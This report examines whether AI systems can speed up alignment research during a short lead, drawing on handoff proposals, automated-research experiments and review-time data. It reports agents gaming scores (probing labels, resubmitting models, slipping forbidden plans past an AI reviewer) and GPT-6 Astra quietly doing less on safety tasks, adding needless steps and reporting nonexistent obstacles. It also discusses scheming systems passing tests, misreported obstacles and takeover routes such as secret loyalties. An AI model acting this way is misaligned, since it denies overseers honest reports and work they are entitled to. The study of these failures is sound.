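*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions, which both proposals combine. A company hands off trust when it puts its AI systems in a position to take over if they chose to. It hands off decisions when the systems in practice decide what happens, even if a person still signs off. The draft compares that person to a child king with a powerful vizier. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

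AI systems will have to wait for people until people hand off decisions to them. A company that handed off trust but not decisions would risk a takeover while its AI researchers still waited for approval. The AI Futures Project expects most powerful actors to make roughly this mistake, handing off trust too early and decisions too late. A company with a six-month lead could use up much of it this way and gain little of the extra speed.

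However, humans can have good reasons to keep making the decisions themselves. An honest, obedient chief executive may still take risks that the board would never choose, and an honest, obedient AI system could do the same.

One critic of the draft found its terms imprecise. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but it sounds odd to say that the shareholders have handed off trust. The critic would rather ask how much oversight there is and how many independent systems check one another. Those things are easier to measure, although the draft's distinction still helps show where the speedup comes from. In a comment on the draft, Greenblatt describes his own proposal as a nearly complete handoff of safety decisions at an AI company.

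### Objections and replies

A scheming system has a strong incentive to behave well in tests, since passing them is how it gets control. Greenblatt concedes that his tests are unlikely to withstand deliberate manipulation. One is a trial run in which the AI systems work on a long project for a fifth of the time they would have after the handoff. At 50 times human speed, a one-month trial gives each copy more than four years of thinking. But people might need months or years to judge the result of a conceptual project, and a scheming system could pass by doing the project well.

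In the discussion of Clymer's proposal, one participant asked what a company should do when it catches an AI system planning to turn on it. Training the system not to think that way may only teach it to hide the thought, and the company then can't tell whether it has solved the problem. Clymer replied that researchers could use one detection method to check whether training against another had worked, and so learn which kinds of training avoid the problem. He agreed that this takes a good deal of paranoia, and he regards preventing early systems from scheming as most of what people have to solve. His reply gives a leading company good reason to keep some of its detection methods out of training.

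Greenblatt thinks it may be right to hand off trust to AI systems even when there is a serious chance they are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. In the comments on the draft, one of its authors urged him not to normalise this, but accepted that the alternatives might be worse.

AI systems that aren't scheming could still produce persuasive but mistaken conceptual work. Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI system to give them good ones. If judges always choose the most reassuring essay, a system trained on their choices will learn to write reassuring essays. Clymer answered that he would train systems to imitate how careful people change their minds, instead of the opinions those people hold now. If a system responded to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, its conclusions after decades of thinking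 should be about as good as theirs would have been.

Another participant thought that good behaviour might not carry over to a new job. For example, a kind musician who took charge of a country's economy might ruin it, even if the kindness was real. Greenblatt shares some of this concern. In his comments on the draft, he suggests that AI systems lacking wisdom, or not really trying on work that is hard to check, might be a bigger obstacle in practice than AI systems seeking power.

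His essay proposes that the company test for the problem by training some versions with deliberately poorer human oversight and then judging their work by a better standard. If the work were much worse, the company should expect similar trouble on tasks where even its best oversight is too poor. If it were nearly as good, the company would have some reason to trust the systems further. But this still requires extrapolating from work that people can check to work that they can't, and Canavan and colleagues' early results with that kind of extrapolation were discouraging.

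Clymer and Greenblatt both rely on AI systems to correct early mistakes, but some mistakes would leave nobody able to correct them. A leader that hands off to scheming AIs in the first month also loses the chance that something in the next five months, such as an international agreement or a setback for the rival, would have ended the race and made the risky handoff unnecessary. If such an event had a 5% chance of happening each month, the chance of it happening within those five months would be 23%.

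A company that waits too long to hand off safety work may find that its AI systems can no longer finish it in the time left. It then has to build more capable ones, which uses up more of the lead and may force it to build even more capable ones. The September argument therefore favours an early handoff, but that advice is only as reliable as the estimate of how close the rival is.

Even a handoff that works as intended would give enormous power to whoever commands the AI systems. Corrigible systems have to obey somebody, and Greenblatt leaves open who that should be. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists ways the leader might stop its competitors afterwards, including hacking, planting secret loyalties in rival AI projects, and taking over the world. Human oversight offers little protection, because a chief executive or government trying to seize power could have the safeguards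 changed. Using weaker systems would reduce the danger somewhat, but Greenblatt thinks any system capable enough for handoff is probably already very dangerous if misused.

### Keeping part of the lead for afterwards

If the leader spent its whole lead before the handoff, its AI systems would have to align their successors while a rival was overtaking them. The AI systems might try to give rivals an alignment method that takes few resources to use, persuade governments to regulate rivals, or stay ahead of them, all of which take time. Greenblatt would therefore spend most of the lead before the handoff and leave the rest for the AI systems.

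In the running example, keeping one month in reserve leaves five for research before the handoff, which yield 50 months of progress at a tenfold speedup instead of 60. Greenblatt also gives three months as an example of the extra lead the tax might require, which would leave 30 months of progress. Reserving one month uses a sixth of a six-month lead but half of a two-month one.

At 50 times human speed, each AI researcher would also do about four years of thinking in the month after the handoff. But some of that would go into capabilities research and dealing with rivals, and people would check very little of it. Adding it to the 50 months would mix work that people had checked with work they had taken on trust.

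One month may also be too little. If the AI systems' judgement were poor enough to slow them fivefold, they would need five months to do what Greenblatt hopes they could do in one. A leader six months ahead would then have only one month for everything before the handoff. The AI systems might gain time as they went along, for instance by helping to negotiate an agreement, but the leader couldn't count on that when dividing up its lead.

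Greenblatt expects nobody will know in advance how much time the AI systems need, so the company will have to guess. Its executives would also have to let the AI systems use that time. He warns that the executives might ignore advice to slow down, or order the systems to advance as fast as possible, in which case much of the reserved lead would go into capabilities research.

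## Experiments in which AI systems did alignment research

Handoff would leave AI systems to run years of research on their own. In the experiments published so far, AI systems worked on one problem at a time, usually for a few days, and most of the problems had a numerical score. People chose the problems and decided how to score them.

### Weak models supervising stronger ones

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem at Anthropic, with a weak model supervising a stronger one. The weak model, or teacher, labels some training data and gets part of it wrong. The strong model, or student, trains on those labels. The aim is for the student to end up nearly as accurate as it would have been with correct labels, and the score is the performance gap recovered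 (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. They came up with ideas, trained models, sent predictions to a server that returned the score, and shared findings and code. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, summed up the result as "automated research beats humans". Anthropic's *automated alignment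 researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of each copy's work.

The comparison is biased towards the AI agents, though. The human researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to build on. Two people working eight-hour days would have put in about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked and keep the version that scored best on the test data, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The improvement still looks too large to be luck, but nobody knows how far two people would have got with 800 hours and the same freedom.

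The methods only partly carried over to other tasks. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the student model's predictions from before training, which were much worse for code.

The researchers also used Anthropic's production training system to test one method on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 in earlier tests, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the model's judgements, since they tried only one way of asking for them. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it was the study's only test on a model of the size a leading developer would care about.

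The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a question was often the right one, so an agent could ignore the teacher. Agents could also find the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. The scores alone would have overstated the agents' progress on supervision.

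The study also hints at how much extra AI researchers add. When all nine agents started without guidance, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own answers. When each agent started with a different, loosely described direction, scores rose faster and ended higher. This suggests that copies of one model duplicate a lot of work unless somebody divides it up. The study didn't vary the number of agents, so it can't be used to estimate λ in the formula for adding workers.

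### Ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues applied a similar set-up to ten alignment failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. The rules barred the agents from training on a stronger model's answers, so any gain had to come from the method.

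Chen and colleagues scored an attempt on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a very low score on any one benchmark sharply reduced the overall score. For example, an attempt that closes 81% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of about 19%. An attempt didn't count if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

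The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with the best method for each failure also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better on almost every failure in Petri, a test in which an AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the conversations. But when agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise, so they needed the full set that people had chosen and validated.

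The check on the models' other abilities was loose. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before failing. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer might well reject a fix that lowered scores that much.

#### The human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and earned $150 an hour. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen's team implemented and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to surpass it.

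The study doesn't present this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise an idea after seeing how it scored and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts for each failure, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all 150 attempts were equally good, the top score would tend to be more than two and a half standard deviations above their true value. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest available, since people at leading AI companies might have more time and resources to develop ideas.

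The experiment is better evidence about cost. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost up to $960, excluding the chips used to train the small models. One untested idea from a human researcher took eight hours and cost $1,200, so a developer could have agents try about 150 of their own ideas for less. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

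They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, which seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that assigning different directions helped. The results may differ because agents in the later study all began with a survey of existing research, so they already had many ideas to choose from. In a single test on sycophancy, removing that survey lowered the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

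#### What "well-characterized" means

The paper version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "Reliably" from the original title and adds "Well-characterized". The main text doesn't explain the change, but the new title matches the abstract's conclusion, which both versions limit to "well-characterized failures". The paper version is also more careful elsewhere, for instance describing the methods as "largely preserving" general abilities in places where the first version left out "largely".

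A failure is well characterized in this sense if people know what it looks like and have reliable tests for it. To leave room for measurable progress, the authors also excluded any combination of model and failure in which the untrained model scored above 90% or below 5% on one of the benchmarks. From the remaining models, they chose the one with the most room to improve. This is a sensible way to test whether agents can fix a measurable problem, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a problem that nobody has measured yet. The authors list unknown or rare failures as one way their approach could break down.

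Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier study. The authors searched the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became the method the authors reported for a failure. But the authors point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a leader can infer little from the low rate about a system that was trying hard.

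#### Aligning a stronger model

Another experiment in the study closely resembles the plan for using a lead, because a slightly weaker system worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods, a restriction meant to keep the work cheap. After more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on a Petri test covering all ten failures. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72% after full alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for open models use hundreds of thousands or more.

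This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that weaker systems can align stronger ones. But the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of test that produced the 65% figure. Anthropic's full training may also have improved behaviour that the test doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their fixes last when a model gets much more reinforcement learning on other tasks. A leader would need to know this before it resumed training its systems to be more capable.

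The agents could also try many methods because each test was quick. In the experiments on small models, 150 attempts shared among five agents came to 30 each, or 15 hours of training per agent. Some failures may show up only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, 30 in a row would take 90 days, or half of a six-month lead. The authors worry that such slow tests could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

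### Research questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would answer a question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Neither paper was public at the time, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional credit for chips, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

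The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents had made unprincipled choices of data and experiments and had drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents started well, proposing directions close to those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets, got negative results, and presented those as substantive findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

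Negative results from small tests would be especially dangerous in alignment research, where people often hope to find "no sign of deception". If a model deceives nobody in 20 test conversations, its true rate of deception in such conversations could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A leader that missed this weakness among many AI-written papers could end its pause on very little evidence.

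The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of running the better experiment they needed, so more AI reviewers would probably not have helped much. This weakens the case for using AI reviewers to save people's time on open-ended work, although a reviewer that stopped a bad paper before a person read it would still be useful.

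Kirgis and colleagues used only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also looked at AI research in general, not specifically at alignment research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same problems, so the result isn't specific to one model. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers.

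Opus 4.8 was also the model that beat the human ideas in the study of ten failures. Chen and colleagues told their agents which failure to fix, which benchmarks to improve and which shortcuts to avoid. The NeurIPS questions came with no such guidance. The two studies differ in other ways too, but they suggest that the same system could greatly speed up one part of alignment research while doing little for another.

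### Less work on safety tasks

An AI system could also be capable of alignment research and still do it badly. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that when its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, worked on safety, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a project to evaluate sabotage by AI models stalled for days with Astra but moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

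OpenAI tested Astra on pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety version and about 16% for the capabilities version. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap.

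OpenAI then left out various runs to see what might explain the difference:

| Runs left out | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where its reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious about work that looks risky, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during Astra's reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't established which part of the training caused it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that don't appear in Astra's written reasoning.

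People who read the report disagreed about how worrying this is. thezvi quotes Nate Soares, who thinks surprises like this show that developers don't know what is going on inside their systems and should back off from having AI improve itself. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the behaviour came from discomfort with certain tasks and wasn't especially malicious. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it didn't want to help.

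The gap nearly disappears in the last row, which supports roon's view of the motive. But Nanda's point matters more to a leader that has a few months for safety work. If an AI system refuses a task, people can give it to another system, but if it quietly does less than it could, they may conclude that a promising method doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues treat deliberate sabotage and undetected errors as separate ways for automated alignment research to fail. Astra's behaviour resembles both in part, because the model sometimes chose to withhold help but apparently wasn't trying to make the research fail.

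Astra did 10 items on safety tasks and 16 on matching capabilities tasks, or about 63% as much. If a leader's alignment research were reduced by the same share, a tenfold speedup would become about 6.3-fold, and six months would yield about 38 months of progress instead of 60. This estimate is rough, because items on a coding checklist are a crude measure of research progress. The behaviour was also much rarer in everyday work at OpenAI, where Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI warned that the true rates might be higher, because Astra may hold back without writing down a decision to do so.

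A leader could go back to an older model that doesn't behave this way, as the researcher on the sabotage project seems to have done, but would lose some capability. Newer models haven't solved the wider problem of honest reporting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both of Astra's successors were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work.

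### From scores to a speedup

None of these experiments measured a speedup, because none compared how long people took to reach equally good results with and without AI help. Wen and colleagues know how long their agents took to reach 0.97, but not how long people would take. The ratio of the eight hours allowed for a human idea to the 6.4 hours the agents needed to beat the best one is 1.25, but this isn't a speedup because the eight hours covered one untested idea, while the agents' time included testing.

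The experiments show that agents can make quick progress on an alignment problem once people have given them a good score to improve. If half of a leader's alignment research were work of this kind and AI did it instantly, the research would go at most twice as fast, so six months would yield at most a year of progress. The true share is unknown, but it may be larger if AI can also take over the engineering in open-ended projects, as it did in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. It may also grow if people learn to turn more of their questions into scores. Wen and colleagues expect designing those scores to become the main bottleneck.

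frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks that anyone could mark easily. So far it is only a proposal, without tasks or results. It could show researchers which tasks they can give to which models, and might reveal a model that does unexpectedly badly on safety work. (frmsaul describes Astra as having been caught "sandbagging", which usually means underperforming on purpose, a stronger claim than OpenAI made.) Companies could also train their models on such tasks, as they already do for capabilities research. That might help capabilities as well, but frmsaul expects the extra effect to be small because so much talent and money already goes into capabilities. Even then, a model's score on the benchmark wouldn't show how much faster alignment research goes with its help.

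The method that Kirgis and colleagues used could eventually measure a speedup on open-ended work. Researchers who have written an unpublished alignment paper know roughly how long their project took. If they spent three months on it, and an agent produced an equally good paper on the same question in six days, the agent would have been about 15 times as fast. This measurement would only be possible if the agent's paper were good enough for the researchers to accept.

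## Measured time spent checking AI-produced work

Estimates of how much checking limits the speedup have so far rested mostly on invented figures, such as 40 hours to produce a result and eight to check it. Most of the real data come from software companies, which keep timestamped records of every change to their code. Some come from mathematics and from AI research in general, but none of the measurements below separates out alignment research.

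Software is probably a favourable case, because automated tests catch many mistakes, users report others, and a company can usually undo a bad change. A leader that misjudged whether its next AI system was safe might not be able to reverse the mistake.

### Code review at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

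| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By the end, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests. On their more cautious assumptions, He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to AI. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

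The reviewers coped with the extra pull requests mostly by approving more of them without comment. Multiplying the total number of pull requests by the share with written comments suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about 1.1 times as many on average.

Suppose a leader's alignment staff behaved the same way when AI systems gave them ten times as much work. They would properly examine about 1.1 times as much, so six months would yield less than seven months of examined progress. The rest of the 60 months of progress would depend on AI reviewers and quick approvals. A leader could examine more by having people check full time, since the median reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month and was also busy producing more code. Reviewers may also have read some work carefully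 and approved it without comment, in which case the 1.1 figure is too low.

The lighter checking did no obvious harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to follow up with a fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures would miss many defects and anything that makes the code harder to maintain. The results are even less reassuring for alignment research, where the most important errors may not show up within two weeks.

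AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of code to the final decision. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. These times include waiting, so they can't be used as the checking time when calculating a limit on the speedup. But delays that long would matter for research whose steps must be done in order. If each step took 73 hours to clear review, six months would allow only about 60 steps.

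At this company, reviewers accepted AI-written changes about as often as other changes. He et al. cite studies of AI agents elsewhere in which reviewers accepted the agents' changes less often. Tests can show that code runs correctly, but a project's maintainers also have to decide whether they want the change and can look after it.

AI reviewers save some of this effort but also create new checking work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but 89% checked whether comments that AI had posted were valid. Its interviews suggested that growing volume may lead teams to adopt AI reviewers, which fits what happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

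### From coding to releases

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared the effects of successive AI tools on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

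Much less of the gain reached users. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases, with no matching rise in app downloads or reviews. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports a larger gap, with 741% more code written but only 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. With this elasticity and equal weights, the formula used earlier for compute and labour implies that ten times the AI effort and unchanged human effort would make progress only 1.26 times as fast. Six months would yield about seven and a half months of progress. Even if human effort had a weight of only 10%, six months would yield about 13 months of progress.

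That estimate is too pessimistic for a leader that had planned its pause. The human effort in the study includes everything people do to ship software, such as deciding what to build, and some developers may see no reason to release more often. A leader could reorganise its staff around checking and drop work that only served its customers. Still, the estimate is a warning about adding AI researchers to a company that otherwise works as before.

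### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to check AI-produced work, because a computer can check each step of a proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

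Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%) had proofs verified in Lean at release. Techno-Science puts the share at about 42%, but of the main results. One family can contain several manuscripts, and 42% of 372 is 156, so the two figures probably describe much the same proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others, bringing the total to 17, or 2.4% of the batch. This is a minimum, since it counts only the problems found by then. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its own audit had found them.

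Outside experts worked more slowly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean-verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected other mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Another mathematician was overwhelmed just reading the list of abstracts, which was about 40 pages long.

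By 29 November, nearly eight weeks after the release, mathematicians had offered more impressions and forecasts than verdicts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the more than half that still have no Lean verification. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

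Eight weeks isn't a measure of checking time either, because few mathematicians had any duty to read the manuscripts. As a rough estimate, using Leike's figure of 12 hours to review a conference paper, checking the batch would take about 8,700 hours, or just over two weeks for a team of 100 working on nothing else. Twelve hours is probably too few for a long proof in an unfamiliar style. With enough chips, the model could also produce another batch the same day.

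When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February, it warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, its staff helped prepare the manuscripts, formalised the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. In October, OpenAI published about 37 times as many results, and a company representative said that about half had not been fully verified. Much of the checking therefore fell to mathematicians outside the company. A leader doing secret alignment research during a pause would have no such outsiders to rely on.

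### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

If Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, so nobody has to check the steps by hand. People still have to decide whether the formal theorem expresses the problem they care about and whether the result is new or important. If they want to build on the ideas, they also have to understand the proof.

Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that about 10,000 agents working at once took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Producing the proof therefore took about five times as long as checking it, but both figures measure machine time.

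People needed far longer to check the solution, which OpenAI published on 8 September. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the written paper. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that mathematicians were still trying to follow the work two months after its release. A leading AI developer that insisted on understanding each result of this difficulty before building on it could get through three in a row in six months.

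In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics. Five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while they checked it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that for the main result they mostly checked that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. He calls their assessments of the material on two further theories highly incomplete.

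Woit also rejects OpenAI's claim that one part completes the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, because the construction has no Higgs field. He is a harsh critic who regards the whole announcement as a publicity stunt, but his objection is about what the mathematics describes, which a proof checker can't settle.

Machine checking would help a leader only with the research it can formalise. In the earlier example, a result takes 40 hours to produce and eight to check. If people could accept 42% of the results without spending any time on them, the average checking time would fall to 4.6 hours and the limit on the speedup would rise from 5 to 8.6. Six months would then yield up to 52 months of progress instead of 30. If only a tenth of alignment research came with machine-checkable proofs, which seems closer to the case today, the limit would be 5.6 and six months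 would yield up to about 33 months of progress.

### Human help with research tasks

The measurements closest to alignment research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

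This figure measures steering more than checking. It records whether people stepped in, but not how many minutes they spent or how long they took to decide the result was good. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may be the hardest for people to check.

The missing minutes greatly affect how much progress a short lead can yield. Suppose a task would take a person six hours, half of such tasks need a 30-minute intervention, and checking each result takes another 30 minutes. People then spend an average of 45 minutes per task, which limits the speedup to eight, so six months yield at most 48 months of progress. If checking takes two hours instead, the limit falls to about 2.7 and the yield to at most 16 months. OpenAI's figure is equally consistent with both cases.

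OpenAI also found that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of a person's, and people did nothing but supervise, each hour of human time would produce 3.1 hours of work. Six months would then yield about 19 months of progress.

That isn't an upper limit, because the ratio was rising quickly. An agent may do more in an hour than a person, or spend the hour on something useless. Agents were also freeing up some time for skilled staff. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. A leader could move the staff who ran them to checking.

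Checking whether a whole piece of research is correct may take much more time than steering an AI through a six-hour task. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, experts reviewed two complete AI-written papers and rejected both, so the hours they spent reviewing produced nothing a leader could use.

To work out its own limit, a leading company would need to know how long skilled people take to produce a piece of alignment research unaided, and how long they take to decide whether to rely on an AI system's version of it, including time spent on versions they reject. None of these sources gives both times for the same piece of work. The company would also have to plant some known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, because fast checking is of little use if they don't. It could collect this data before any pause by having its alignment researchers log their reviewing hours for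 a few months on projects they already give to agents. The results would be most useful if the company recorded experiments and conceptual work separately.

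## Whether capabilities research speeds up by the same factor

The same AI systems can do both alignment and capabilities research, so a leader has to think about capabilities research too, however quickly people can check the alignment research. How much this matters depends on which work the leader assigns them.

Suppose AI speeds up both alignment and capabilities research tenfold, and the leading company keeps advancing its capabilities. In six months it does five years' worth of alignment research, but it also makes five years' worth of capabilities progress, so its alignment methods have to work on a more advanced system. Without AI help, the company would have reached the same capabilities in five years, with the same amount of alignment research done. If alignment research speeds up only threefold while capabilities research still speeds up tenfold, the company reaches those capabilities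 with only 18 months' worth of alignment research.

If the leader stops advancing its capabilities, it no longer matters how much AI could speed up its own capabilities research. All 60 months of alignment research then apply to the same system.

A leader might also slow capabilities research without stopping it. Suppose it splits its staff and chips evenly between alignment and capabilities research, half the resources produce half the speed, and a follower advances at the leader's old pace. A six-month lead then lasts a year. In that year, alignment research at five times the unaided pace yields 60 months of progress, as much as a full pause would, but capabilities also advance by 60 months. Half the resources would likely produce more than half the speed, which would make both totals larger but still equal. For alignment to advance more than capabilities, either AI has to speed up alignment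 research more, or the leader has to give alignment the larger share of its resources.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

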